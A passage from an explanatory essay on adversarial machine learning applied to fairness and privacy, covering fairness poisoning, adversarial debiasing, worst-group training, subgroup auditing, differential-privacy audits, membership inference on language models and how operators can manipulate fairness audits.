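| Drug use, logistic regression | −14.5 | +43.9 | −24.4 | +83.4 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | −13.4 | +66.5 | −28.1 | +77.0 |
| German credit, decision tree | −10.0 | +21.4 | −21.5 | +76.5 |
| Drug use, decision tree | −13.2 | +11.3 | −20.5 | +72.9 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | −1.7 | −3.6 | −30.6 | +77.5 |

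Across all twelve combinations of data and model, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points under Chan and Tong's attack and 8 points under random anchoring. These figures don't support their description of the loss as comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse. Some loss is unavoidable when a model decides by group alone. If the invented lender approved all of group A and none of group B, its accuracy would drop from 84% to 65%, and the lender would probably notice. Also, few poisoners could supply half of the training data. The experiments show that fairness can collapse under poisoning, but not that a poisoner with 1% of the records could cause this without being noticed.

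A backdoor may be easier to hide, because a fairness test could miss it if none of the test records contained the trigger. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey that lists fairness attacks as their own category, describes one such backdoor, called Un-Fair Trojan.

Defences against ordinary poisoning can miss an attack on fairness. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server, which combines them into one model. Standard defences assume that a malicious update looks unusual. One called Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and others use the median of each parameter or discard extreme values. *Fairis* (2026) points out that a careful fairness poisoner keeps accuracy close to normal, so the update doesn't stand out in size or in predictive behaviour. Its proposed defence weights updates by a fairness score instead. But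 someone must choose which fairness measure to use, and the invented lender, which satisfies equal opportunity but fails demographic parity, would score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### Training against an opponent

The minimax filter described earlier is trained against an opponent to hide a private attribute. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) uses nearly the same game to make decisions fairer. A predictor with weights $W$ and loss $L_P$ estimates an outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. An opponent with weights $U$ and loss $L_A$ predicts the applicant's group from the predictor's output.

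At each step, the opponent changes $U$ to reduce $L_A$. Write $g_P$ and $g_A$ for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor moves its weights in the direction opposite to

$$g_P-\frac{g_P\cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A\rVert_2^2}\,g_A-\alpha\,g_A.$$

The first term makes predictions more accurate. The middle term removes any part of the accuracy step that would affect the opponent. The last term makes the opponent's guesses worse, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

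Without the middle term, the predictor's update can help the opponent by reducing its loss. Suppose the predictor has two weights, with $g_P=(1,1)$, $g_A=(1,0)$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without the middle term, the expression is $(1,1)-(0.5,0)=(0.5,1)$. Moving against it lowers the first weight, which reduces the opponent's loss. With the middle term, the expression is $(1,1)-(1,0)-(0.5,0)=(-0.5,1)$. Moving against it raises the first weight, which increases the opponent's loss, while the predictor's own loss still falls.

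The fairness definition depends on what information the opponent receives. The earlier figures for the invented lender illustrate this, assuming the opponent guesses as well as possible from the lender's decisions.

| Definition to enforce | What the opponent sees | Correct guesses without the decision | Correct guesses with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The decision | 100 of 200 | 126 of 200 |
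| Equalized odds | The decision and whether the applicant would repay | 130 of 200 | 132 of 200 |
| Equal opportunity | The decision, for applicants who would repay | 50 of 70 | 50 of 70 |

Under equal opportunity, the decision doesn't help the opponent, because the lender already approves 80% of good applicants in both groups. It does help under the other two definitions, so training would keep adjusting the predictor. In practice, the opponent's input is the predictor's score, because a yes-or-no decision provides no gradient for training.

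Removing the group from the model's inputs wouldn't have the same effect. In an artificial test, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell had a model predict an outcome from a person's group $r$ (0 or 1) and a measurement $u$ that tended to be higher in group 1. Ordinary training gave a score of about $0.7u+0.7r$. A model with only $u$ would still have favoured group 1. Training for demographic parity gave about $0.6u-0.6r+0.6$, which subtracts points from group 1 to cancel its advantage in $u$. Two people with the same measurement therefore get different scores if they are in different groups.

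They also trained a model to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, aiming for equalized odds between women and men. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners wrongly labelled high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

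Both gaps nearly closed, but the model hardly improved at recognising women with high incomes. It missed 2 fewer high-earning women and 222 more high-earning men. If a prediction of high income led to a loan, women would gain 2 deserved approvals and 193 mistaken ones. Equalized odds requires only that error rates be equal across groups, so a model can satisfy it by doing worse on one group rather than better on the other.

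The theory guarantees fairness only if the adversary is optimal, the predictor fools it completely, and training converges. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell acknowledge that neural networks rarely meet the assumptions behind their convergence proof. Their census model often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds until they increased $\alpha$ gradually during training, and badly chosen settings made training diverge quickly.

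### When the opponent misses something

Elazar and Goldberg's Twitter experiment showed that an opponent's failure can be misleading. By the end of training, their opponent did no better than chance at predicting an author's race, but a new classifier using the same internal representation still did.

The messages in that experiment were evenly split between groups in every class, which is rare in real hiring or lending data. Elazar and Goldberg therefore repeated the sentiment test with data in which the groups' shares differed between positive and negative messages. A new classifier then recovered race with 73.5% accuracy if the network had trained without an opponent, 60.6% with one opponent, and 58.6% with five. Training against two opponents removed less information about race than training against one, leaving accuracy at 70.8%. Every larger opponent they tried also removed less than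 the original one, so an operator can't assume that a stronger opponent removes more.

A new classifier could also recover race from the messages the network had trained on, so they ruled out the explanation that the network had learned to hide race only in those messages. Rare words seem to be part of the cause. The messages that new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words, which training may not have adjusted often enough.

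A leak of this kind doesn't prove that the model's decisions discriminate, since the layers that produce them may not use the leaked information. An operator that cares only about its own decisions can compare them across groups directly. The leak matters more when others reuse the representation. Elazar and Goldberg tested DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis and advertised as a general-purpose text encoder. Classifiers recovered race from its output with 84.7% accuracy, although nobody had trained DeepMoji to detect race.

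Later methods such as Obliviator try to remove the statistical dependence itself, so the result depends less on finding the best opponent. For any method, Elazar and Goldberg recommend the simpler step of training a separate classifier afterwards, preferably on new data, and trusting its score over the opponent's.

### Training for the worst-off group

The chooser comes from a different idea of fairness, which the philosopher John Rawls's work inspired: make the worst-off group as well off as possible. If $L_s(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on group $s$, training solves

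$$\min_\theta\,\max_s\,L_s(\theta).$$

Minimizing the worst-performing group's loss has the same form as robust training, except that the inner maximum is over groups instead of perturbations. The maximum specifies whose errors count, and nobody actually chooses the group.

Suppose one model is 80% accurate on group A and 88% on group B, and another is 82% and 83% accurate. The chooser picks group A both times because accuracy is lower there, so the second model ranks higher even though its average is lower. Unlike equalized odds, this rule never favors a model for being less accurate on the better-off group. It also permits a large gap between groups if accuracy on the worse-off one can't be improved.

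Often the operator doesn't know which group each person belongs to. US lenders, for instance, generally may not ask applicants about race or sex. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) addressed this problem with distributionally robust optimisation, which lets the adversary pick any set of people above a minimum size. If the smallest group to protect makes up 20% of the data, the model is trained to reduce the average loss of the 20% it predicts worst, whatever their group. With ten applicants, those are the two with the largest losses.

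Those two may not belong to any group that needs protection. One may have repaid in full but be wrongly recorded as having defaulted. As the model improves, its loss on that record grows, and the chooser picks it more consistently.

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, limit the chooser to patterns that a simple model can recognise. The chooser becomes a second model $f_\phi$, which reads each person's features $x_i$ and label $y_i$ and gives a score between 0 and 1. With $n$ people, the weight on person $i$ is

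$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The second model adjusts its scores to increase the weighted loss, and the main model then trains to reduce it. The 1 added to each weight ensures that everyone keeps some influence. With four people scored 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. A linear $f_\phi$ worked best on the small datasets tested. It can single out a region, such as low scores combined with a favourable label, but it can't pick out mislabelled individuals scattered across the data.

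They compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows the AUC of the worst-off group by race and sex. For distributionally robust optimisation, it shows the better of two versions.

| Data | Ordinary training | Distributionally robust optimisation | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
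| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The gains from reweighting are small, and on COMPAS the worst-off group did slightly worse than with ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suspect errors in the COMPAS labels, and they found race harder to predict from the features in COMPAS than from those in the other two datasets. In a separate experiment that supports the concern about labels, they set the minimum group size to 20% and flipped labels at random. Reweighting and distributionally robust optimisation performed almost equally until more than 20% of labels were wrong, and then distributionally robust optimisation became much worse. At that point mislabelled people could fill the chooser's whole selection.

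Another method, which reduces the gap between groups, left the worst-off group in the census data with an AUC of 0.835, lower than with no fairness method. But on the law school data it did slightly better than reweighting, at 0.805.

Lahoti and colleagues could check all this because their test data recorded race and sex. An operator without such records can't tell whether the method has helped.

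### The learner and the auditor

Even with full records, an operator may check the wrong groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population divided equally among black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that approves only the black men and the white women. The classifier approves half of each race and half of each gender, but it rejects every black woman.

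Their solution is a game between an auditor and a learner. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, which is the subgroup's share of the population times the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. The learner looks for the classifier that minimizes error plus a penalty, which is $C$ times the amount by which the violation exceeds a tolerance $\gamma$.

Here is one round, with 100 people, $\gamma=0.025$ and $C=1$. The numbers of errors are invented.

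| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black men approved | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Black women approved | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| White men approved | 0 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| White women approved | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Error | 20% | 26% |
| Violation for black women | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 |
| Error plus penalty | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.26 + 0 = 0.26 |

The learner starts with the first classifier. The auditor picks black women (the other three subgroups have equally large violations), and the learner switches to the second classifier. With $C=0.5$, the learner's loss with the first classifier would have been only 0.25 and it would have kept that classifier, so the auditor affects the outcome only if the penalty is large enough.

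The game continues because, in the version that Kearns and colleagues tested, each player responds to the average of the other's moves so far. Averaged over the two classifiers, the approval rate for black women is 20% and the violation is 0.075, so the auditor flags a violation again. The final model picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds.

The experiment used records of 1,994 US communities. The task was to predict which ones had high rates of violent crime, and always answering "low" gives an error of about 30%. The auditor looked for differences between subgroups in false positives, meaning low-crime communities labelled high-crime. It could define subgroups by any weighted combination of 18 mostly race-related attributes. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from 12% error with a fairness violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no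 violation that the auditor could find. All these figures come from the training data.

The definition leaves small groups exposed. Because a violation is multiplied by the group's share, a group containing 2% of all communities, all of them low-crime, could never reach 0.025 even if the model mislabelled every one. Some allowance for group size is necessary, since rates in tiny groups are mostly chance. The auditor's choice of groups must also be limited, because an auditor that could choose any set of people would always choose the ones the model got wrong. Mislabelled records cause the same problem for distributionally robust optimisation. The set of groups the chooser may pick from is like the attacker's budget in security. It must be large enough that the guarantee isn't trivial and small enough that a useful model can satisfy it.

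Searching this set is also hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is computationally equivalent to a learning problem with no known efficient solution in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup. They use ordinary regression as a practical substitute. Such an auditor can prove that a violation exists by finding one, but when it finds nothing, it may have missed one, as Elazar and Goldberg's opponent did.

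### Similar people, similar outcomes

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups, and requires a model to treat similar people similarly. *fAux* (2022) shows how closely this resembles robustness. Let $d_{in}$ measure the difference between two inputs and $d_{out}$ the difference between two outputs. A model is robust near a given input $x$ if

$$d_{in}(x,x')\le\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\;d_{out}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)<\delta\qquad\text{for every }x'.$$

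Individual fairness imposes the same condition on every pair of people. Researchers can therefore borrow tools from security, including searches for pairs that a model treats differently without good reason.

The analogy has limits. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) notes that fairness has to hold uniformly, while a robustness guarantee can vary from input to input and shrink to almost nothing near the decision boundary. A lender that approves everyone with a score of at least 0 rejects an applicant at −0.01 and approves one at 0.01, although the two are almost identical. Any fixed cut-off on a continuous score does this, so it cannot satisfy individual fairness. The score itself can, and so can a lottery in which the chance of approval rises gradually with the score.

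A small change also means something different in fairness. A security researcher can choose a convenient norm because the perturbed picture still shows the same cat. Two loan applicants are different people, and whether they count as similar is a moral and political question. A norm chosen for convenience would not separate a change from "male" to "female", which alters one entry in a record and arguably should never matter, from a modest difference in income, which may be a good reason for a different decision.

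*Individual Fairness Revisited* proposes starting with a model and finding the measure of similarity it implies, which people can then debate. Under the lender's score of 2 × income + savings − 10, a difference of one unit of income between two applicants counts as much as a difference of two units of savings. People can disagree about whether that is right without knowing any mathematics. To obtain guarantees for neural networks, the paper uses randomised smoothing, a technique first developed as a defence against adversarial examples.

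Individual fairness can also conflict with the group measures. The artificial model that reached demographic parity by subtracting points from one group gives different scores to people with the same measurement, so it fails individual fairness if only that measurement should count. A lender that rejects everybody satisfies both individual fairness and demographic parity, so neither is enough without some requirement of accuracy.

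### Does robust training widen accuracy gaps?

Operators who harden a model against evasion may make it less fair. Two studies of image classifiers reported this in October 2020. *To be Robust or to be Fair* found that adversarial training produced large differences between classes in accuracy, both on ordinary images and under attack, and reduced performance on classes that were already difficult. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* found differences between classes regardless of the dataset, network design or training schedule, and concluded that adversarial training seemed to make them worse. According to *GF-Score* (2026), accuracy under attack can vary by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

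The two studies differ slightly on the cause. *To be Robust or to be Fair* treats the problem as specific to adversarial training and largely absent from ordinary training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* attributes part of it to classes that look alike, which any classifier tends to confuse.

These gaps are between kinds of object, and a model that recognises trucks better than cats treats no one unfairly. The result does show that average accuracy under attack can hide large differences, so an operator that hardens a system used on people has reason to measure each group separately. It doesn't show that hardening a face recognition system would widen the gap between racial groups.

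Most responses change how the model is trained. *To be Robust or to be Fair* proposes giving more weight to classes that do badly and adjusting the perturbation size for each class, which in effect adds an adversary that chooses classes to the one that chooses perturbations. Later methods adapt the strength of the simulated attack to each class or train more on difficult examples. *GF-Score* instead measures the differences between classes in a trained model, without retraining or attacking it, which is useful for assessing a model someone else built.

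The trade-offs of making classes more equal are less clear. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports that giving weaker classes more weight reduced either overall accuracy or robustness, and that raising the accuracy of a single important class also lowered the average.

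## What does an attack prove when it is used as an audit?

An auditor can use the same techniques as any other technical attacker, but the result has to convince someone else, such as a regulator, a judge or the operator's own engineers. Its strength as evidence depends largely on whether the operator cooperates.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes two uses of an attack. Operators attack their own models before release to measure leaks, while outsiders claim that a model was trained on a particular record, and the operator may dispute that claim. A cooperative operator can let an auditor add records to the training data, retrain the model and watch every step. An outsider can usually only query the model, and an operator that recognises those queries may answer them differently from other people's queries.

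### From an attack to a bound on privacy loss

Differential privacy caps the success of membership inference, so a successful attack rules out small values of $\epsilon$. If an attack correctly flags a share TPR of members and wrongly flags a share FPR of non-members, then

$$\epsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

If $\delta=0$, an attack with a 20% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate implies that $\epsilon$ is at least $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. An operator that claimed $\epsilon=1$ would be wrong, because that guarantee allows a true-positive rate of at most 2.7% at the same false-positive rate.

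Those rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 trials with the record and 1,000 without, and gets 200 correct flags and 10 false ones. With 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 17.6% and the false-positive rate at most 1.8%, which lowers the bound to about 2.3. With only 100 trials of each kind and the same observed rates, the bound would be about 0.8.

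Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, describe the audit as the counterpart of a proof, since the proof gives an upper bound on $\epsilon$ and the audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the code contains an error. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found such a contradiction in the published code for a private training method that had seemed to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. They concluded with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not provide the claimed privacy.

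A reliable counterexample is the strongest kind of result an audit can give, because one is enough to refute a guarantee. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes making tests for such counterexamples part of software development, as a "privacy debugger". The auditor looks partly inside the program, because testing only inputs and outputs works poorly on software that chains many components.

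### Auditing with a single training run

Estimating the two rates directly can take hundreds of training runs, which is too expensive for a large model. Steinke and colleagues' method needs only one run. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses whether each canary was included and may skip the uncertain ones.

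If $\delta=0$, each guess is right with probability at most $e^{\epsilon}/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$, which is 73.1% at $\epsilon=1$. An auditor who makes 1,000 guesses would expect at most 731 correct ones. With 770 or more correct, the auditor could reject, with 95% confidence, the claim that $\epsilon=1$.

Most of these audits test DP-SGD, the standard method of differentially private training. It limits how much each record can influence each update to the model and adds random noise. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Steinke and colleagues found that $\epsilon$ was at least 1.8, while the proven upper limit was 4. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that this auditing method does not give a tight bound even for adding Gaussian noise to a number.

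Turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the scores and fit one bell curve to those of canaries that were in the data and another to those of canaries that were not. A wider gap between the curves means a larger leak. Their auditor sees the noisy update at every step. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) instead searches for canaries that are easier to detect in the finished model.

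| Audit | What the auditor sees | Proven $\epsilon$ | Lower bound found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues | Every training step | 4 | 1.8 |
| The same method, rerun by Agrawal and colleagues | Every training step | 8 | 3.3 |
| Agrawal and colleagues' own method | Every training step | 8 | 6.7 |
| Random canaries in *Optimizing Canaries* | Finished model | 8 | 0.15 |
| Optimised canaries in *Optimizing Canaries* | Finished model | 8 | 0.39 |

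Stronger guarantees are harder to audit. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports lower bounds close to zero for every type of canary tested at a proven $\epsilon$ of 1. The bounds also varied widely from run to run at all privacy levels.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Four of the audits in the table tested models with the same proven $\epsilon$ of 8, yet their lower bounds ranged from 0.15 to 6.7. A low bound can mean that the auditor had too little access, chose poor canaries or used a weak test, so an operator that knew only the lowest figure could not safely conclude that its model leaked almost nothing.

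Operators have a reason to prefer the optimistic reading, because strong guarantees make models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites CIFAR-10 results in which private training reached about 60% accuracy with $\epsilon$ near 1, while exceeding 80% required an $\epsilon$ of about 8. At that value, the guarantee allows one person's record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 3,000.

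Modi and colleagues then added a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious records during training. They designed the filter to keep the same proven upper bound. With it, a range of existing audits gave an $\epsilon$ of about 0, and the model lost almost no accuracy. Modi and colleagues accept two explanations: the filtered method may leak less than the proof allows, or existing audits may miss some leakage.

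The filter protects the records it removes, because the model stops learning from them. But auditors often use mislabelled or unusual canaries, which such a filter is likely to catch, so the filter also removes the auditor's means of measurement. Modi and colleagues checked the other records and found none nearly as exposed as a canary is in unfiltered training. This result is reassuring about the attacks they tried, but only the proof covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

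### How well does membership inference work on language models?

Strong membership inference attacks compare the target model with reference models, some trained with the record being tested and some without it. Few researchers can afford to do this for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text.

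The measure of success was AUC, with members as the positive cases, so random guessing scores 0.5. When the models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, as is common in practice, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repeating the training text made the attack more effective. When a 140-million-parameter model went through the same text ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

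An average can hide a few certain cases, so the highest scores matter more for an accusation. Hayes and colleagues took a collection in which half the texts were members and looked at the 1,000 that the attack most strongly identified as members. Of those 1,000, 287 were not members, so someone who accused the operator over each one would be wrong 29% of the time. For many texts, the verdict could change if the training data were in a different order.

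These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear how vulnerability depends on size. The AUC didn't rise steadily when the amount of training text grew with the model, but larger models were more vulnerable when the amount stayed fixed. Hayes and colleagues also had an advantage over outsiders because they knew exactly how the target was trained and could train similar models. Some earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 with weaker attacks, but they used text from after the model's training date as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer text.

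### Can membership inference prove that a model trained on someone's work?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the problem would remain even with a much better attack. To convince a judge, a writer has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if it had not been trained on her article. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore the share of models trained without the article that the attack would still flag as trained on it. Measuring this rate requires training such models, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could rarely afford to repeat the training.

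Testing the attack on other articles doesn't solve this. Suppose half of all models trained without the article would, by chance, predict its text unusually well, so the true false-positive rate is 50%. If the one available model predicts none of 1,000 other unseen articles unusually well, the writer will estimate a rate of 0%.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing models, and Zhang, Das and colleagues object to each. Articles published after the training cutoff mention new events and may differ in style, and the model may react differently to them for that reason alone. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference but covers only a short period. It may also fail to detect that a site's articles were used for training, because an operator whose cutoff is February 2023 may have collected them a year earlier.

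Dataset inference, mentioned earlier as an option for owners of unmarked images, can compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. But a final version usually differs in quality from its drafts, and publication also changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but never on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because so many pages mention the name.

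The same problem affects smaller works that others copy or paraphrase. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks often mistake close neighbours of a training record for members. In their courtroom scenario, the accused operator discredits the auditor by showing how often the attack makes this mistake. An attack may therefore show that a model learned from material like the writer's without showing that it used her copy.

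This argument doesn't apply to the privacy audits described above, where the auditor randomly chooses which records go into the training data. A high membership inference score could also still justify asking an operator for its training records, even if it would be weak evidence on its own.

### Inserting a record chosen at random

A writer can avoid the problem by preparing before she publishes. She makes a list of meaningless strings, picks one at random and hides it in the page, for example in code that browsers don't display. Later she measures how well the model predicts each string on the list and ranks them. If the list $\mathcal{X}$ has $|\mathcal{X}|$ strings and she accuses the operator only when hers is among the top $k$, then

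$$\text{false-positive rate}\;\le\;\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

With 1,000 strings and $k=10$, the rate is at most 1%. At most 10 strings can be in any model's top 10, and a model that never saw the string the writer chose can rank it there only by chance. That chance comes from her own random draw, so she doesn't need to know anything about the training data or train another model.

The bound requires the draw to be truly random and to have no other effect on the training data. A meaningless string that readers can't see helps meet the second condition, because people are unlikely to quote it the way they quote "Harry Potter". A sceptical judge would also want proof that the writer made the list and the choice before testing the model, which the writer could provide by depositing both with a third party. If another site copied her page and the hidden string, a positive result would show that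 the text had reached the model, but not how.

*Copyright traps for large language models* (2024), by Meeus and colleagues, proposed a similar use of inserted text, but Zhang, Das and colleagues note that it doesn't show how to limit the false-positive rate. The ranking test limits false accusations but may miss many real cases. A model may not learn a string that appears once among billions of pages, and an operator may delete hidden text before training. The writer also needs the model's probabilities for each string, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

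A watermark spreads the random choice through the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a program that writes or rewrites the text chooses green words more often. In an example that Zhang, Das and colleagues cite, a passage with an expected 9 green words had 28, which would happen by chance with a probability of about $7\times10^{-14}$. That probability is for the marked text itself, and a model trained on such text has a weaker bias toward green words. They report that this bias is detectable with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is marked. Few individual writers could supply 5% of the text for a large general model, so the method is better suited to large publishers or smaller models.

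An owner who inserted nothing can still try to make the model reproduce the work. If a short prompt leads to a long, unusual passage that matches the original word for word, coincidence is a poor explanation because so many other continuations were possible. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest that the passage should be at least about 50 tokens (words or parts of words), or two to three sentences. Failing to extract the work is also little evidence that it wasn't in the training data. When Hayes and colleagues tried to extract texts that their attack had correctly identified as training data, the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

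### Pairs that differ only in a protected attribute

An audit for discrimination can look for two inputs that are identical except for a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but get different decisions. If $x$ stands for everything else in an application and $a$ and $a'$ are two values of the attribute, the auditor looks for

$$f(x,a)\ne f(x,a').$$

Random testing can be slow. Suppose the lender from earlier, which approves when 2 × income + savings − 10 is at least 0, secretly adds half a point for applicants in group A. The bonus changes the decision only for those whose score without it is between −0.5 and 0. If these scores are spread evenly from −10 to 10, a random application has a 2.5% chance of exposing the bonus.

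An auditor can do better by searching near the decision boundary, as an evasion attack does. With income fixed at 3, the lender rejects applicants from both groups when their savings are 2 and approves them when their savings are 6. The auditor tries the midpoint, 4, and the lender approves both applicants. With savings of 3, it rejects both. With savings of 3.5, it approves the applicant from group A and rejects the one from group B. An auditor who can inspect the model can also use its gradient to reach the boundary.

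If the model gives the same answer every time, a single pair proves that the attribute affects at least one decision. It doesn't show how many people this affects, or whether anyone resembling the invented applicants has ever applied. A group statistic calculated from real applicants measures the size of a gap, but not its cause. The two can disagree completely:

| Lender | Pair with different decisions | Gap in approval rates |
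|---|---|---|
| Adds half a point for group A, but no real applicant is near the boundary | Yes | None caused by the bonus |
| Ignores group but relies on a postcode that closely tracks it | None | Possibly large |
| Adjusts scores by group to reach demographic parity | Yes | None |

The search also depends on what counts as changing only one attribute. If an auditor changes the entry for sex but leaves a first name, a maternity leave or membership of a women's club, the resulting applicant may be unrealistic, and the search may miss discrimination that works through those details. To change them as well, the auditor must judge which differences are part of the attribute. As with privacy attacks, a search that finds no pair may have missed one.

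### How an operator can pass by manipulation

Everything so far assumes that the auditor tests the system people use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what the regulators would have found. The regulators then found fewer scam advertisements, although Meta had not systematically checked its advertisers.

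An operator can manipulate a group statistic by changing only a few answers. Each changed answer moves a group's approval rate by 1 divided by the number of people from that group in the audit. To reduce a gap $d$ to a permitted level $\tau$, an operator needs to change at least $(d-\tau)\times n_{\min}$ answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group. With 200 people in each group, hiding one percentage point of the gap takes two changes. The invented lender, with 100 applicants per group, would need 16 changes to reduce its gap from 26 points to 10.

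*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other ways to cheat an audit, such as publishing a biased sample of decisions or giving fair-looking explanations for unfair ones. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that an operator can also cheat with ordinary methods for making a model fairer, by applying them to the auditor's queries but not to decisions about its users. In their experiments on employment records and photographs of celebrities, this could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points.

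In one study, an auditor already knows the correct answers for some records and becomes suspicious if the operator makes too many mistakes on them. If the operator also knows those records and the auditor's threshold, it can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. Keeping the records secret only partly prevents this. In a smile-recognition test, the unfairness an operator could hide fell to zero as the auditor used more records. In the other three tests, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 records. Even an honest operator's model makes mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate some errors, and a dishonest operator can use that tolerance to hide unfairness.

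Godinot and colleagues instead require the operator to answer a large set of cases and commit to the answers. The auditor then reads a random selection, using a cryptographic method that hides from the operator which cases it chose. The auditor already knows the real answers to some cases, for instance because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary user. If the operator has altered even one of these answers, the auditor detects the manipulation.

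They calculated the chance of catching an operator that wanted to hide half of its unfairness, when the auditor had 50 check cases.

| Data and protected attribute | Ordinary audit | Hidden selection |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card default, gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the operator is. The calculations assume that the operator removes the entire gap across the large set to be reasonably sure of passing. An operator that removed only half the gap would alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, so the check cases would be no more likely to expose it, but it would run a substantial risk of failing the fairness test. The hate speech result is poor because the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8%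 of the cases, so very few changes were enough to remove the gap. The method also can't stop an operator from treating the whole set differently from its real users.

Cryptographic proofs can go further and show that answers came from a particular model without revealing the model, but they need more cooperation from the operator and can require much more computation. None of these methods helps if the auditor is dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* considers a group of auditors who combine their results. One of them secretly works for the platform and submits false reports to shift the joint estimate.

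## What changes when no one is defending?

"No defender" can mean three different things. The operator may welcome the change, as a lender does when it tells a rejected applicant how much more to save before reapplying. There may be no attacker or defender, as when an engineer looks for the smallest change that makes her own digit classifier fail. Or the person altering the data may assume, perhaps wrongly, that the operator won't react, as people who cloak their photos against face recognition often do. Al-Maliki and colleagues' view that socially useful attacks face no defender fits the first two cases but not the third, because the people cloaking their photos have an opponent who may respond.

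### What drops out of the threat model

Without a defender, the search for a change remains, but training the model to withstand that change (the outer minimisation in robust training) becomes optional. Secrecy, detection and the order of moves also lose their usual roles.

| Part of the threat model | If the operator welcomes the change | If there is no person on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Outer minimisation | The operator keeps the rule as it is and honours its advice | Engineers may retrain on the failures they find, but don't have to |
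| Secrecy | The operator tells the person what to change | The tester has full access to the model |
| Detection | The person must be able to see the change and carry it out | The change must leave the correct label beyond doubt |
| Order of moves | The rule must stay the same until the person reapplies | The model stays fixed during the test |

The order of moves can still hurt a loan applicant. If the lender retrains its model while she is saving toward a target, she may reach the target and be rejected again, even though nobody tried to stop her.

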